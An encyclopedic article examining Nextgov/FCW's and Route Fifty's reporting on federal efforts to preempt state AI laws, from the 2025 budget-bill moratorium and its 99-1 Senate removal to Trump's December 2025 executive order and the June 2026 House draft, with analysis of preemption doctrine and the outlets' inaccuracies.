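# Nextgov/FCW's coverage of federal preemption of state AI laws

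## The outlet, its stories and what preemption means

Nextgov/FCW is an American trade publication that covers technology in the US federal government. Since May 2025 its reporters have followed federal attempts to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat published a draft law that would suspend some state AI laws for three years. These attempts are usually called federal preemption, which strictly means federal law displacing state law.

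Most of the state laws at issue are narrow. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI, according to figures from New York University's Center on Tech Policy cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images without consent. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or made campaigns disclose it. Only Colorado passed a broad law, with duties for the developers and users of AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, medical care or a place at school. People who want Congress to step in call the result a patchwork, meaning that a company has to follow different rules in different states.

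### The outlet and its owner

FCW began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal information technology, and Nextgov followed in 2008, according to Nextgov/FCW's *About* page. The two competed until 2021, when GovExec, which already owned Nextgov, announced in August that it was buying the part of 1105 Media that published FCW (GovExec, 2021). Washington Technology, a sister title sold in the same deal, named the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners as GovExec's backer in *We're part of another GovExec media buy* (2021). The editors announced in May 2023 that they were merging the two publications. *Combining FCW and Nextgov* (Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider, 2023) explained that federal technology, policy and procurement had grown together and that the coverage had to as well.

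Nextgov/FCW's readers are federal technology staff and the contractors who sell to them. Its owner, GovExec, makes money from both groups. It calls itself a platform "for companies serving the public sector" and sells those companies data, marketing and access to officials. The coverage could therefore favor technology vendors, some of whom strongly want preemption. The first of the stories, Nextgov/FCW's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*, shows little sign of this, since it quotes four critics of the moratorium and one supporter. GovExec's business has a clearer effect on where some of the news comes from. Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025) and Route Fifty's *Congress' AI moratorium isn't dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025) both report on Rep. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, defending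 the moratorium at GovExec's own events.

Route Fifty is GovExec's news site on state and local government. In November 2024, GovExec merged Route Fifty's editorial team with Nextgov/FCW's and put one executive editor, Jessie Bur, in charge of both (GovExec, 2024). Nextgov/FCW's *Contact Us* page lists four staff reporters: Natalie Alms, David DiMolfetta, Edward Graham and Alexandra Kelley. The two sites share stories, so the same article can appear under either name.

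### The stories

Besides the May 2025 article on the House bill, Nextgov/FCW has two stories on preemption on its own site: *White House considers order to preempt state AI laws* and *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

Four more stories are available as Route Fifty copies, and there is good evidence that they came from Nextgov/FCW. McCormick spoke to Nextgov/FCW for the May 2025 story, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, did so for *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* uses statements that senators sent to Nextgov/FCW. Briefly, a news aggregator, has summaries of all four under the same headlines, each with a link to Nextgov.com.

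There is no such evidence for four other Route Fifty stories: *AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025), *AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders* (2026), *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) and *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025), the report on the signed executive order. Some of them may well have run on both sites, because the newsroom is shared, but the table credits them to Route Fifty alone.

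| Date | Headline | Event | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation | House committee takes up the moratorium | Nextgov/FCW |
| May 2025 | Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field | McCormick defends the moratorium as the House votes | Route Fifty copy; Nextgov.com, per Briefly |
| July 2025 | Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium | Senate vote | Route Fifty copy; Nextgov.com, per Briefly |
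| July 2025 | AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' | Reactions to the vote | Route Fifty |
| July 2025 | Congress' AI moratorium isn't dead yet, Rep. McCormick says | McCormick promises another attempt | Route Fifty copy; Nextgov.com, per Briefly |
| November 2025 | White House considers order to preempt state AI laws | Draft executive order | Nextgov/FCW |
| December 2025 | Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation | Signed executive order | Route Fifty |
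| January 2026 | AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders | State technology chiefs respond to the order | Route Fifty |
| February 2026 | AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says | Obernolte looks back on the moratorium | Route Fifty copy; Nextgov.com, per Briefly |
| June 2026 | Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years | House draft bill | Nextgov/FCW |
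| June 2026 | Worries mount about another state AI law preemption | State lawmakers respond to the draft | Route Fifty |

There is no entry for June 2025, when senators were rewriting the moratorium. Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025), published that month, was about a bipartisan task force's proposals for AI guardrails.

### Preemption and the Constitution

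The dispute continued after the latest story in the table. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported the position of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has opposed every federal move since the December order. Whether the group is right depends on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law the "supreme Law of the Land", a phrase quoted in The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*. When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, judges must apply the federal one. Congress can say in a statute that it displaces state law. Courts can also infer this, for instance where nobody could obey both laws, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it has left no room for the states.

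An executive order is not a law of this kind. The law firm Loeb & Loeb wrote in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) that only Congress can legislate and so preempt, and that the president has to work through other means. An agency's regulation can preempt state law if a statute gives the agency the power to issue it. In *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission override local technical standards for cable television on that basis. The privacy group is therefore right about presidents, but it is right about agencies only as long as Congress has not given one of them that power. Estrada (2025), a lawyer, argued in the *Rutgers Law Record* that no federal statute preempted state AI regulation.

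Congress's power to preempt state laws also has limits. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court rule that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. The rule comes from *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Court threw out a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. A bare moratorium on state AI laws looks vulnerable under this rule, but its defenders could argue that it gives AI companies a right to be free of such laws. In the same opinion, the Court approved a 1978 statute that bars states from regulating airline rates, routes and services, because it read the statute as giving airlines a similar right.

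Courts can also strike down state laws when Congress has not acted. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and the Supreme Court has long read it as also implying a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down a state law that treats out-of-state businesses worse than local ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they strike down a law that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. That is hard to prove. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. An AI company whose only complaint is that one state's rules affect its product everywhere would probably lose. Even if it won, this would not strictly be preemption,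 because no federal statute or regulation would have displaced the state law.

### Four measures under one name

A state might require employers who screen job applicants with AI to test the system for racial bias every year and publish the results. The state attorney general could fine those who don't.

Under a ban on enforcement, the law would stay on the books, but the attorney general could not collect the fine. The 2025 House moratorium was such a ban, and it included no federal bias test to replace the law. Nextgov/FCW wrote in the opening sentence of its report that states would lose the power to enforce "new" laws. However, the bill text quoted later in the story covers "any law or regulation", so the ban would have applied to a hiring law from 2023 as well as one from 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, also read the ban as covering virtually any state or local AI law.

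A funding condition leaves the hiring law in force, but the state loses a federal grant unless it drops the law. Congress used this method in 1984, when it withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and the Supreme Court allowed it. How well it works depends on how much the state needs the grant. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts such conditions among the failed moratorium attempts in Congress. A president who sets conditions by executive order has less freedom than Congress, because they must fit the statute that provided the money.

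The third route is a lawsuit. Justice Department lawyers would ask a federal judge to block this one hiring law, arguing perhaps that forced publication of test results violates the First Amendment, or that the testing duty burdens interstate trade. The ruling would leave other states' laws unchanged. The December 2025 order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to bring such suits. According to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, its first success came in Colorado. The AI company X.AI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that. Because the state had already agreed to a pause, the case provides little evidence of how a judge would rule against a state that contested the suit.

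Only a federal standard is preemption in the full sense. Congress would write its own rule on bias testing for employers to follow, and the statute would determine how much of the state's rule it overrode. Federal laws vary widely in how much they leave to the states. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe food labeling, where states may enforce the federal rules but not change them, and car emissions, where only California can seek permission to set its own rules. States can demand more than a federal minimum (a "floor") but not more than a federal maximum (a "ceiling").

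The June 2026 draft is narrower than its headlines suggest. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not rules on how people deploy and use them. The imaginary hiring law governs use, so it would probably survive. Nextgov/FCW's story on the draft mentions the three-year period but not that the ban is limited to laws on development.

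Route Fifty's December story also uses "preempt" loosely. It opens with Trump signing an order "to federally preempt" state AI regulations, but the rest of the article is about lawsuits, grant money and preparations for a federal standard. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) more precisely described the order as aiming to thwart state rules "through lawsuits and funding cuts". Some of the federal effort is political rather than legal. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, which can stop a bill before there is any law to preempt.

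### The broadband money and the budget procedure

The grant program these stories mention most often is Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD). Congress created it in 2021 with $42.45 billion for states to extend high-speed internet to places that lack it, and the Commerce Department runs it. Some states' allotments exceed what they need to build the networks. The December 2025 order would withhold this surplus, called non-deployment funds, from states with "onerous" AI laws.

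The moratorium first appeared in a budget bill because budget reconciliation limits Senate debate, so a bill can pass with a simple majority. Most other legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which in practice means votes from both parties. The 2025 bill, without the moratorium, passed the Senate 51 to 50 on Vice President J.D. Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. It did not have enough support to pass as an ordinary bill.

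The Byrd Rule limits this shortcut by barring provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no real budgetary effect, or if that effect is merely incidental to their policy. Any senator can object to a provision, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on whether it breaks the rule. Keeping a provision that does takes 60 votes. Otherwise, the bill goes ahead without it.

Nextgov/FCW's first story warned that the moratorium might not survive the rule, because a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported the same doubt but said Republicans could get around the rule by tying the ban to $500 million that the bill set aside for AI in federal agencies. The International Association of Privacy Professionals explained the argument for this link in *Policy analysis US House committee seeks moratorium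 on state AI rules*. Conflicting state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI, so the government would struggle to buy the systems it had budgeted for. The association expected critics to call the link contrived.

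## The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill and its removal

The Senate never tested the argument that the ban would help the government buy AI. In June 2025 Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision as a condition on broadband grants. The provision went through five main versions in seven weeks.

| Version | Whom it bound | Length | Exceptions | Penalty |
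|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 11 | Every state | 10 years | Laws that ease the use of AI; some general laws | None stated |
| House-passed, May 22 | Every state | 10 years | The same, plus provisions with criminal penalties | None stated |
| Cruz's first text, June 5 | Every state, on a literal reading | 10 years | No exception for criminal penalties | Loss of BEAD money |
| Cruz's "temporary pause", June 25 and 27 | States that received new BEAD money | 10 years | General laws still exempt | Loss of BEAD money, in a disputed amount |
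| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 29 | States that received new BEAD money | 5 years | Named types of law, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | As before |

### The House versions

On May 11, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) released text that would bar states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI for ten years and give the Commerce Department $500 million for federal AI systems. The committee advanced the text by 29 votes to 24.

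The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 on May 22. IAPP described two changes made to the moratorium before the vote. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems "entered into interstate commerce". That wording excluded little, since most commercial software crosses state lines. The second change let states keep enforcing provisions that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material.

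The ban covered "automated decision systems" as well as chatbots. The House-passed text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defined these systems to include statistical models and data analytics that influence human decisions by producing a score or recommendation. An insurer's pricing formula could meet that definition.

Obernolte told a House hearing that states could still use their consumer protection laws against AI companies, as long as those laws did not single out AI. The moratorium's exceptions supported this less clearly than he suggested. They set three conditions joined by "and": a law's main purpose had to be to ease the use of AI, it could not put a substantive requirement on AI that it did not also put on comparable systems, and any fee had to be reasonable. Read literally, the exceptions would not cover an ordinary fraud law, which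 fails the first condition. A court might have avoided that result by holding that a fraud law does not regulate AI.

Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* and the July story on McCormick repeated Nextgov/FCW's inaccurate description of the ban as covering "new" laws. Yet the Route Fifty story also quoted a letter from 40 state attorneys general warning that the bill would affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws". Supporters of the moratorium also understood it to cover existing laws. The National Retail Federation backed a pause on "both future and existing" laws in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision*. A reader who relied on the news stories would have thought that the ban would not affect Colorado's law, for instance.

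### Why the Senate turned the ban into a condition

Nextgov/FCW was right about the Byrd Rule. The House's ban would probably have violated it, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2025), and Cruz's rewrite anticipated the problem. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) explained that the rule allows a policy requirement that is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Congress could use a budget bill to offer Tennessee money on the condition that it stop enforcing an AI law, but not simply to order the state to stop.

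Cruz's first attempt, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) printed in full, did not quite do this. It wrote the moratorium into the BEAD statute, added $500 million to the program and let the Commerce Department withhold or take back grants from states that broke the moratorium. But the ban still applied to every "eligible entity", which in practice meant every state, whether or not it took any money. The wording supports the reading in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025), by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that a state could lose grants for violating the ban but could not escape the ban by declining grants.

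The think tank also wrongly expected a true funding condition to fail the Byrd Rule. The parliamentarian cleared a revised version in a ruling that became public on June 21, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported. The revision called the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025). The new name made no legal difference, but the revision also limited the pause to states that had BEAD money "obligated" to them after the bill became law. (The government obligates money when it formally commits it to a recipient, which can be long before it pays.) In principle, a state could now avoid the pause by refusing the money.

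Less than a week after clearing the provision, the parliamentarian met Cruz and Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, on the night of June 25 and raised new concerns, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. Axios's *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) cites a source who said nobody could tell whether the new $500 million or the $42 billion already in the program depended on the pause. Republicans released another version of the text on June 27, and the parliamentarian affirmed that day that the provision met the rule.

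### $500 million or $42.45 billion

Cantwell calculated in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the extra $500 million was only about 1.2 percent of the existing BEAD money. Utah had been counting on $317 million from BEAD, and would have received a little under $4 million more if Congress had divided the new money in the same proportions. Few states would have given up their AI laws for that amount, but the threat of losing the whole grant would have been hard to resist.

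Cruz said that only $500 million was at stake. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) quotes a committee press release saying that a state had to pause its laws "if-and only if" it chose to take some of that money. Cruz's office added that the government had already obligated the older $42.45 billion in BEAD money and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the $500 million. This argument relied on timing, because the funding bar applied to money obligated "on and after the date of enactment".

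Cantwell, by contrast, read the same clause as covering all money made available under "this section", meaning the entire BEAD statute. The June 25 text also applied the bar to money for "any other subgrantee", meaning the companies that would build the networks. The federal government had obligated money to the states, but no state had yet obligated any to those companies. Under her reading, Utah's $317 million would therefore be frozen until the state certified that it had paused its AI laws, including one that requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. The Commerce Department could also cancel Utah's grant and award it again with the new condition attached.

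In *The AI Moratorium*, LawAI researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed with Cruz about the funding bar and with Cantwell about the power to cancel grants. They concluded that the bar applied only to the new money and any later appropriations, but that the cancellation clause covered all "grant funds", whatever their source or date. A state that accepted even a few million dollars and then broke the pause, perhaps by accident, could lose its whole BEAD grant. A state that refused the new money was safer but still at some risk, because the department might cancel its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and could then return the money only on the new terms.

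This is the most convincing reading of the June 25 text, and Cruz's office came close to accepting its main point. By June 30, the office said that states could have BEAD money rescinded, but only if they took the extra funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). So the pause was voluntary, as Cruz said, but a state that took the extra funds risked losing far more than its share of the $500 million.

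It is less clear how far the June 27 rewrite solved the problem. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (Center for American Progress, 2025) found that it dealt with nearly every objection about the older money. Arnold and Bullock thought their objections still stood. Cantwell now argued instead that the Commerce Department could make states accept the extra money as part of their broadband plans. The text alone could not settle that, since much depended on how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would use the power. Lutnick had posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a voluntary program worth a few million dollars to a typical state could hardly have done.

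### The compromise and the vote

Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium from the start. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt certain types of state law, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. These laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal. The think tank argued that the list merely clarified an existing exemption for general laws, and that states would find ways to stretch it.

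Cantwell objected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids...* that social media companies facing lawsuits over harm to children could argue that the suits put an undue burden on their recommendation algorithms. Old laws against robocalls might also be blocked. Arkansas has banned automatic dialing for recorded sales calls since 1981, and such a law is not "generally applicable" because it treats a machine differently from a human caller.

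Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. On Monday evening she joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins of Maine and Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts in an amendment to strike the whole section, which also contained the $500 million. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted for the amendment. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it and later that day also voted against the entire budget bill.

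The moratorium had a better chance of surviving than the final margin suggests. Party-line votes that night split 53 to 47. Before the deal, The Texas Tribune (2025) counted Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the most ardent Republican opponents. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side had joined those four, the amendment to remove the moratorium would have passed with 51 votes. Without Blackburn it would have had 50, and a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. Collins or Jerry Moran of Kansas, whom News From The States expected to oppose the moratorium, might still have provided the deciding vote. But a count this close is consistent with Cruz's claim, reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed. Cruz also said that Trump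 had called it "a terrific agreement". Once the compromise collapsed, Republicans who liked the idea had little reason to defend a losing provision at four in the morning.

Senators who voted to strike the moratorium could still support federal preemption. Blackburn objected to the order of events, saying states should keep their powers "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Cantwell also wanted a federal framework. The moratorium the Senate rejected would have paused state regulation without setting federal rules, and it drew wide opposition, including from 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general.

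Nextgov/FCW's July story correctly reports the vote count, the sponsors and the failed negotiations. It does not mention that Cruz voted to strike the moratorium, which would have been the best way to warn readers against taking the margin at face value. It quotes Markey calling the vote a "clear message" and the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology calling it a "resounding rebuke", without further comment.

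### What would have happened to Tennessee's laws

The July story said the moratorium could have halted enforcement of Tennessee's laws on AI deepfakes and on AI in education, but it did not name the laws. The best known of the deepfake laws is the ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers from unauthorized AI imitations, as The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025) explained. The education law is probably a 2024 law requiring school boards and public universities to adopt policies on AI use.

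Under the House text, Tennessee would have had no choice. Any provision of its deepfake laws that carried a criminal penalty would have survived. The fate of the rest would have depended on whether a court saw the ELVIS Act as a general law about publicity rights or as a law aimed at AI. The second view is more plausible. In another commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) noted that the act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their output. On that view, a singer's civil suit might also have been blocked, because the House text included civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose on AI alone. The education law was much safer. It requires schools to write policies and imposes no duties on AI companies, so it is hard to see it as regulating AI systems.

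Under the Senate text that the 99 senators struck, Tennessee could have refused the new money and kept enforcing both laws. If it had accepted, it would have had to pause the ELVIS Act for ten years or risk losing grants, possibly including its older broadband money. An AI company might also have sued to enforce the pause. Bullock and Arnold thought such private suits would probably be possible, since courts had allowed them under the similarly worded airline statute.

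The compromise would have shortened the pause to five years and named the kind of law Blackburn wanted to protect. But Arnold and Bullock expected Tennessee's ELVIS Act to fail the "disproportionate burden" test, because its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, and so to fall outside the exemption Blackburn had negotiated.

The July story conflates the House and Senate texts. It says that states enforcing AI laws "would have risked losing federal funding", which describes the Senate text. It then describes a halt in enforcement, which only the House text would have caused automatically. Under the Senate text, enforcement would have stopped only if Tennessee had taken the money or yielded to pressure over its older grant.

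### Predictions of a second attempt

Within weeks, Route Fifty reported that another attempt was likely and might succeed. The ALFA Institute, a technology accelerator backed by former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, wrote that the idea would "live to fight another day". At GovExec's summit, McCormick answered "100%" when asked whether he would keep pushing for the moratorium. Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose committee had written the first version, also promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy. These predictions were fairly safe because the people making them intended to revive the idea themselves.

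They were right that it would return. The executive order of December 2025 again tied the issue to broadband money and put an estimated $21 billion of it at stake, according to Lawfare, many times the $500 million in Cruz's bill. The suggestion that a second attempt might succeed in Congress has not yet been borne out. Nearly a year after the vote, the House sponsors of the June 2026 proposal had only a draft.

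## The executive order and the 2026 proposals for a federal law

House Republicans tried again in November 2025, four months after the Senate vote. Their leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump supported the idea and said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung recounts. The Byrd Rule would not have applied, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and few Democrats would vote to suspend state laws without federal rules to replace them. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans would look for another bill in which to include the provision, and the final defense bill left it out.

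By then the White House had drafted an executive order, which did not need a vote by Congress. Nextgov/FCW reported on the draft in November without mentioning the defense bill, so its readers did not learn that the White House was preparing the order while Congress was still considering a law.

### The draft and the signed order

The draft, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", criticized state legislatures for introducing more than 1,000 AI bills. On December 11, Trump signed a version with a milder title, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The signed order dropped the criticism about the 1,000 bills but kept the main measures that Nextgov/FCW had described. One measure became slightly weaker. Under the draft, federal agencies would "take immediate steps" to review their grants to states, while the signed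 order requires a review but sets no deadline. The White House also added a list of state laws that any federal legislation it recommended should not preempt.

Nextgov/FCW wrote that the draft would discourage states from passing "any new" AI regulations. As with the moratorium, "new" was misleading. In the signed order, Trump told the Commerce Department to evaluate "existing State AI laws" and told agencies to consider asking states to stop enforcing laws they had already passed.

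| Measure | Who acts | Deadline | Statute cited | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | None | Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado; no ruling on the merits |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b) | No sign of publication |
| Notice on BEAD non-deployment funds | Commerce's communications chief | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)-(f) | Penalty depends on the list |
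| Reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list | None | Deadline depends on the list |
| Statement on deceptive AI output | Federal Trade Commission | March 11, 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45 | Proposed on July 1, 2026 |
| Recommended legislation | White House AI and science advisers | None | None | Framework of March 20, 2026 |

### Lawsuits, the list and the money

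The attorney general did not need new powers to set up the task force, since the Justice Department can already sue states. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Conflict with that policy is not itself a legal ground for a suit, so the task force needs another. The order suggests that a state law might unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or be "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The last phrase gives the attorney general wide discretion over which states to sue, but a judge would still decide whether the law was unlawful.

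The Commerce Department's list matters because other parts of the order depend on it. A state becomes ineligible for the broadband money only if the list identifies one of its laws as onerous, and the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days begin only when the list is published. The statute Trump cited for the list concerns the department's work on telecommunications and information policy, and a list published under it would not itself stop any state from enforcing its laws. At a minimum, the department had to name laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

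The list was due on March 11, 2026, but it seems not to have appeared. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast described how the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested each federal move from the order onward. The article covers the order, the March framework and the trade commission's statement, but no list. The group would hardly have ignored an official list of condemned state laws. This evidence is indirect, but if there is no list, no state has yet become ineligible for broadband money under the order's terms.

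The legal basis for withholding that money is also doubtful. The cited provisions of the BEAD statute cover how states apply for grants and what they may spend them on, and do not mention AI laws. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state funding conditions clearly, and the conditions must have some connection to the grant's purpose. The order tries to supply that connection by requiring the department's notice to explain how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. But a rule about AI in hiring would probably not hinder broadband construction. The order makes states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a court could find that federal law allows no such condition.

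Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* reports that more than 160 legislators from 28 states listed telehealth, cybersecurity and training for telecom workers among the states' planned uses for this money.

Other federal grants are at risk too. Agencies have to consider whether they can require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives a discretionary grant, one whose recipients the agency chooses. The condition could apply to any law that the task force has challenged, so a state might face it as soon as the Justice Department sued, before any judge had ruled. Nextgov/FCW's November story covers the threat to other grants, but Route Fifty's December story on the signed order mentions only the broadband money.

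### The two commissions

The order directs the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The commission regulates communication by wire and radio. It would need authority over AI developers to preempt state law, and the order cites no statute that grants it. Route Fifty reported that the proceeding would happen "simultaneously" with the broadband notices, but the proceeding comes after the list.

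The Federal Trade Commission has a clearer statute to work with, the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The administration argues that if a state law makes a company change an AI model's truthful output, the changed output would be false and giving it to customers would be deceptive, so the state law would require what federal law prohibits.

On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after the deadline, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement along these lines. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as Broadband Breakfast quotes it. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would only state the commission's opinion, which courts would not have to accept.

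A deeper problem with the argument is that changing an AI model's output does not necessarily deceive anyone. If a state made a bank change its AI model for scoring loan applicants because the scores unlawfully disfavored older people, the bank would lend to different people, but it could still explain to applicants how it calculates the scores. A court would probably need a much more direct conflict than this before it set the state law aside.

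### What the exemptions protect

Trump's order bars the White House's legislative recommendation from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The White House can add other topics. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, not to the task force's lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list or the conditions on grants. The attorney general could therefore sue over a child safety law even if the White House had advised Congress to leave such laws alone. A state could not enforce the exemptions in court, because by its terms the order creates no rights against the government.

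Route Fifty's story on the signing correctly linked the exemptions to the proposed legislation. Its companion story on legal challenges omitted that link and said that "some state laws are exempt from federal preemption". Both stories also wrongly listed "permitting reform for data centers" among the protected subjects. The order protects laws on data center infrastructure "other than generally applicable permitting reforms", so the White House remained free to propose overriding state permitting rules.

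The story on the signing also misquotes the order as seeking to identify state laws that "warrant change". The order's phrase is "warrant challenge", in a sentence about which laws the Justice Department should sue over.

### Why the order did not preempt anything

Every state AI law remained as enforceable after Trump signed the order as before. Route Fifty's phrase "to federally preempt" therefore describes the order's aim but not its legal effect. The order uses the word only about other measures: existing federal regulations, a standard that the Federal Communications Commission might adopt, the Federal Trade Commission Act, or a law that Congress might pass. Trump justified the order as a way to check state laws "until such a national standard exists".

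Nextgov/FCW's November story had been more useful to readers. In it, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favored federal action, said that executive authority "can only be stretched so far" and that orders last only as long as administrations do. He concluded that Congress would have to act. An order can still change what states do, because a legislature may weaken a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant.

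### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the only state law that the order criticizes by name. The act required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Businesses also had to assess the risks, tell people when AI was involved, and let them appeal unfavorable decisions.

According to the order, the act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The quotation omits the word "unlawful". The act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so unequal results alone did not qualify. The administration's objection still has some merit. A model's prediction can be accurate on average and still lead to unlawful discrimination when a business acts on it, and a developer might have to make the prediction less accurate to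 comply. But the same tension arises when an employer uses a written test that one group passes less often.

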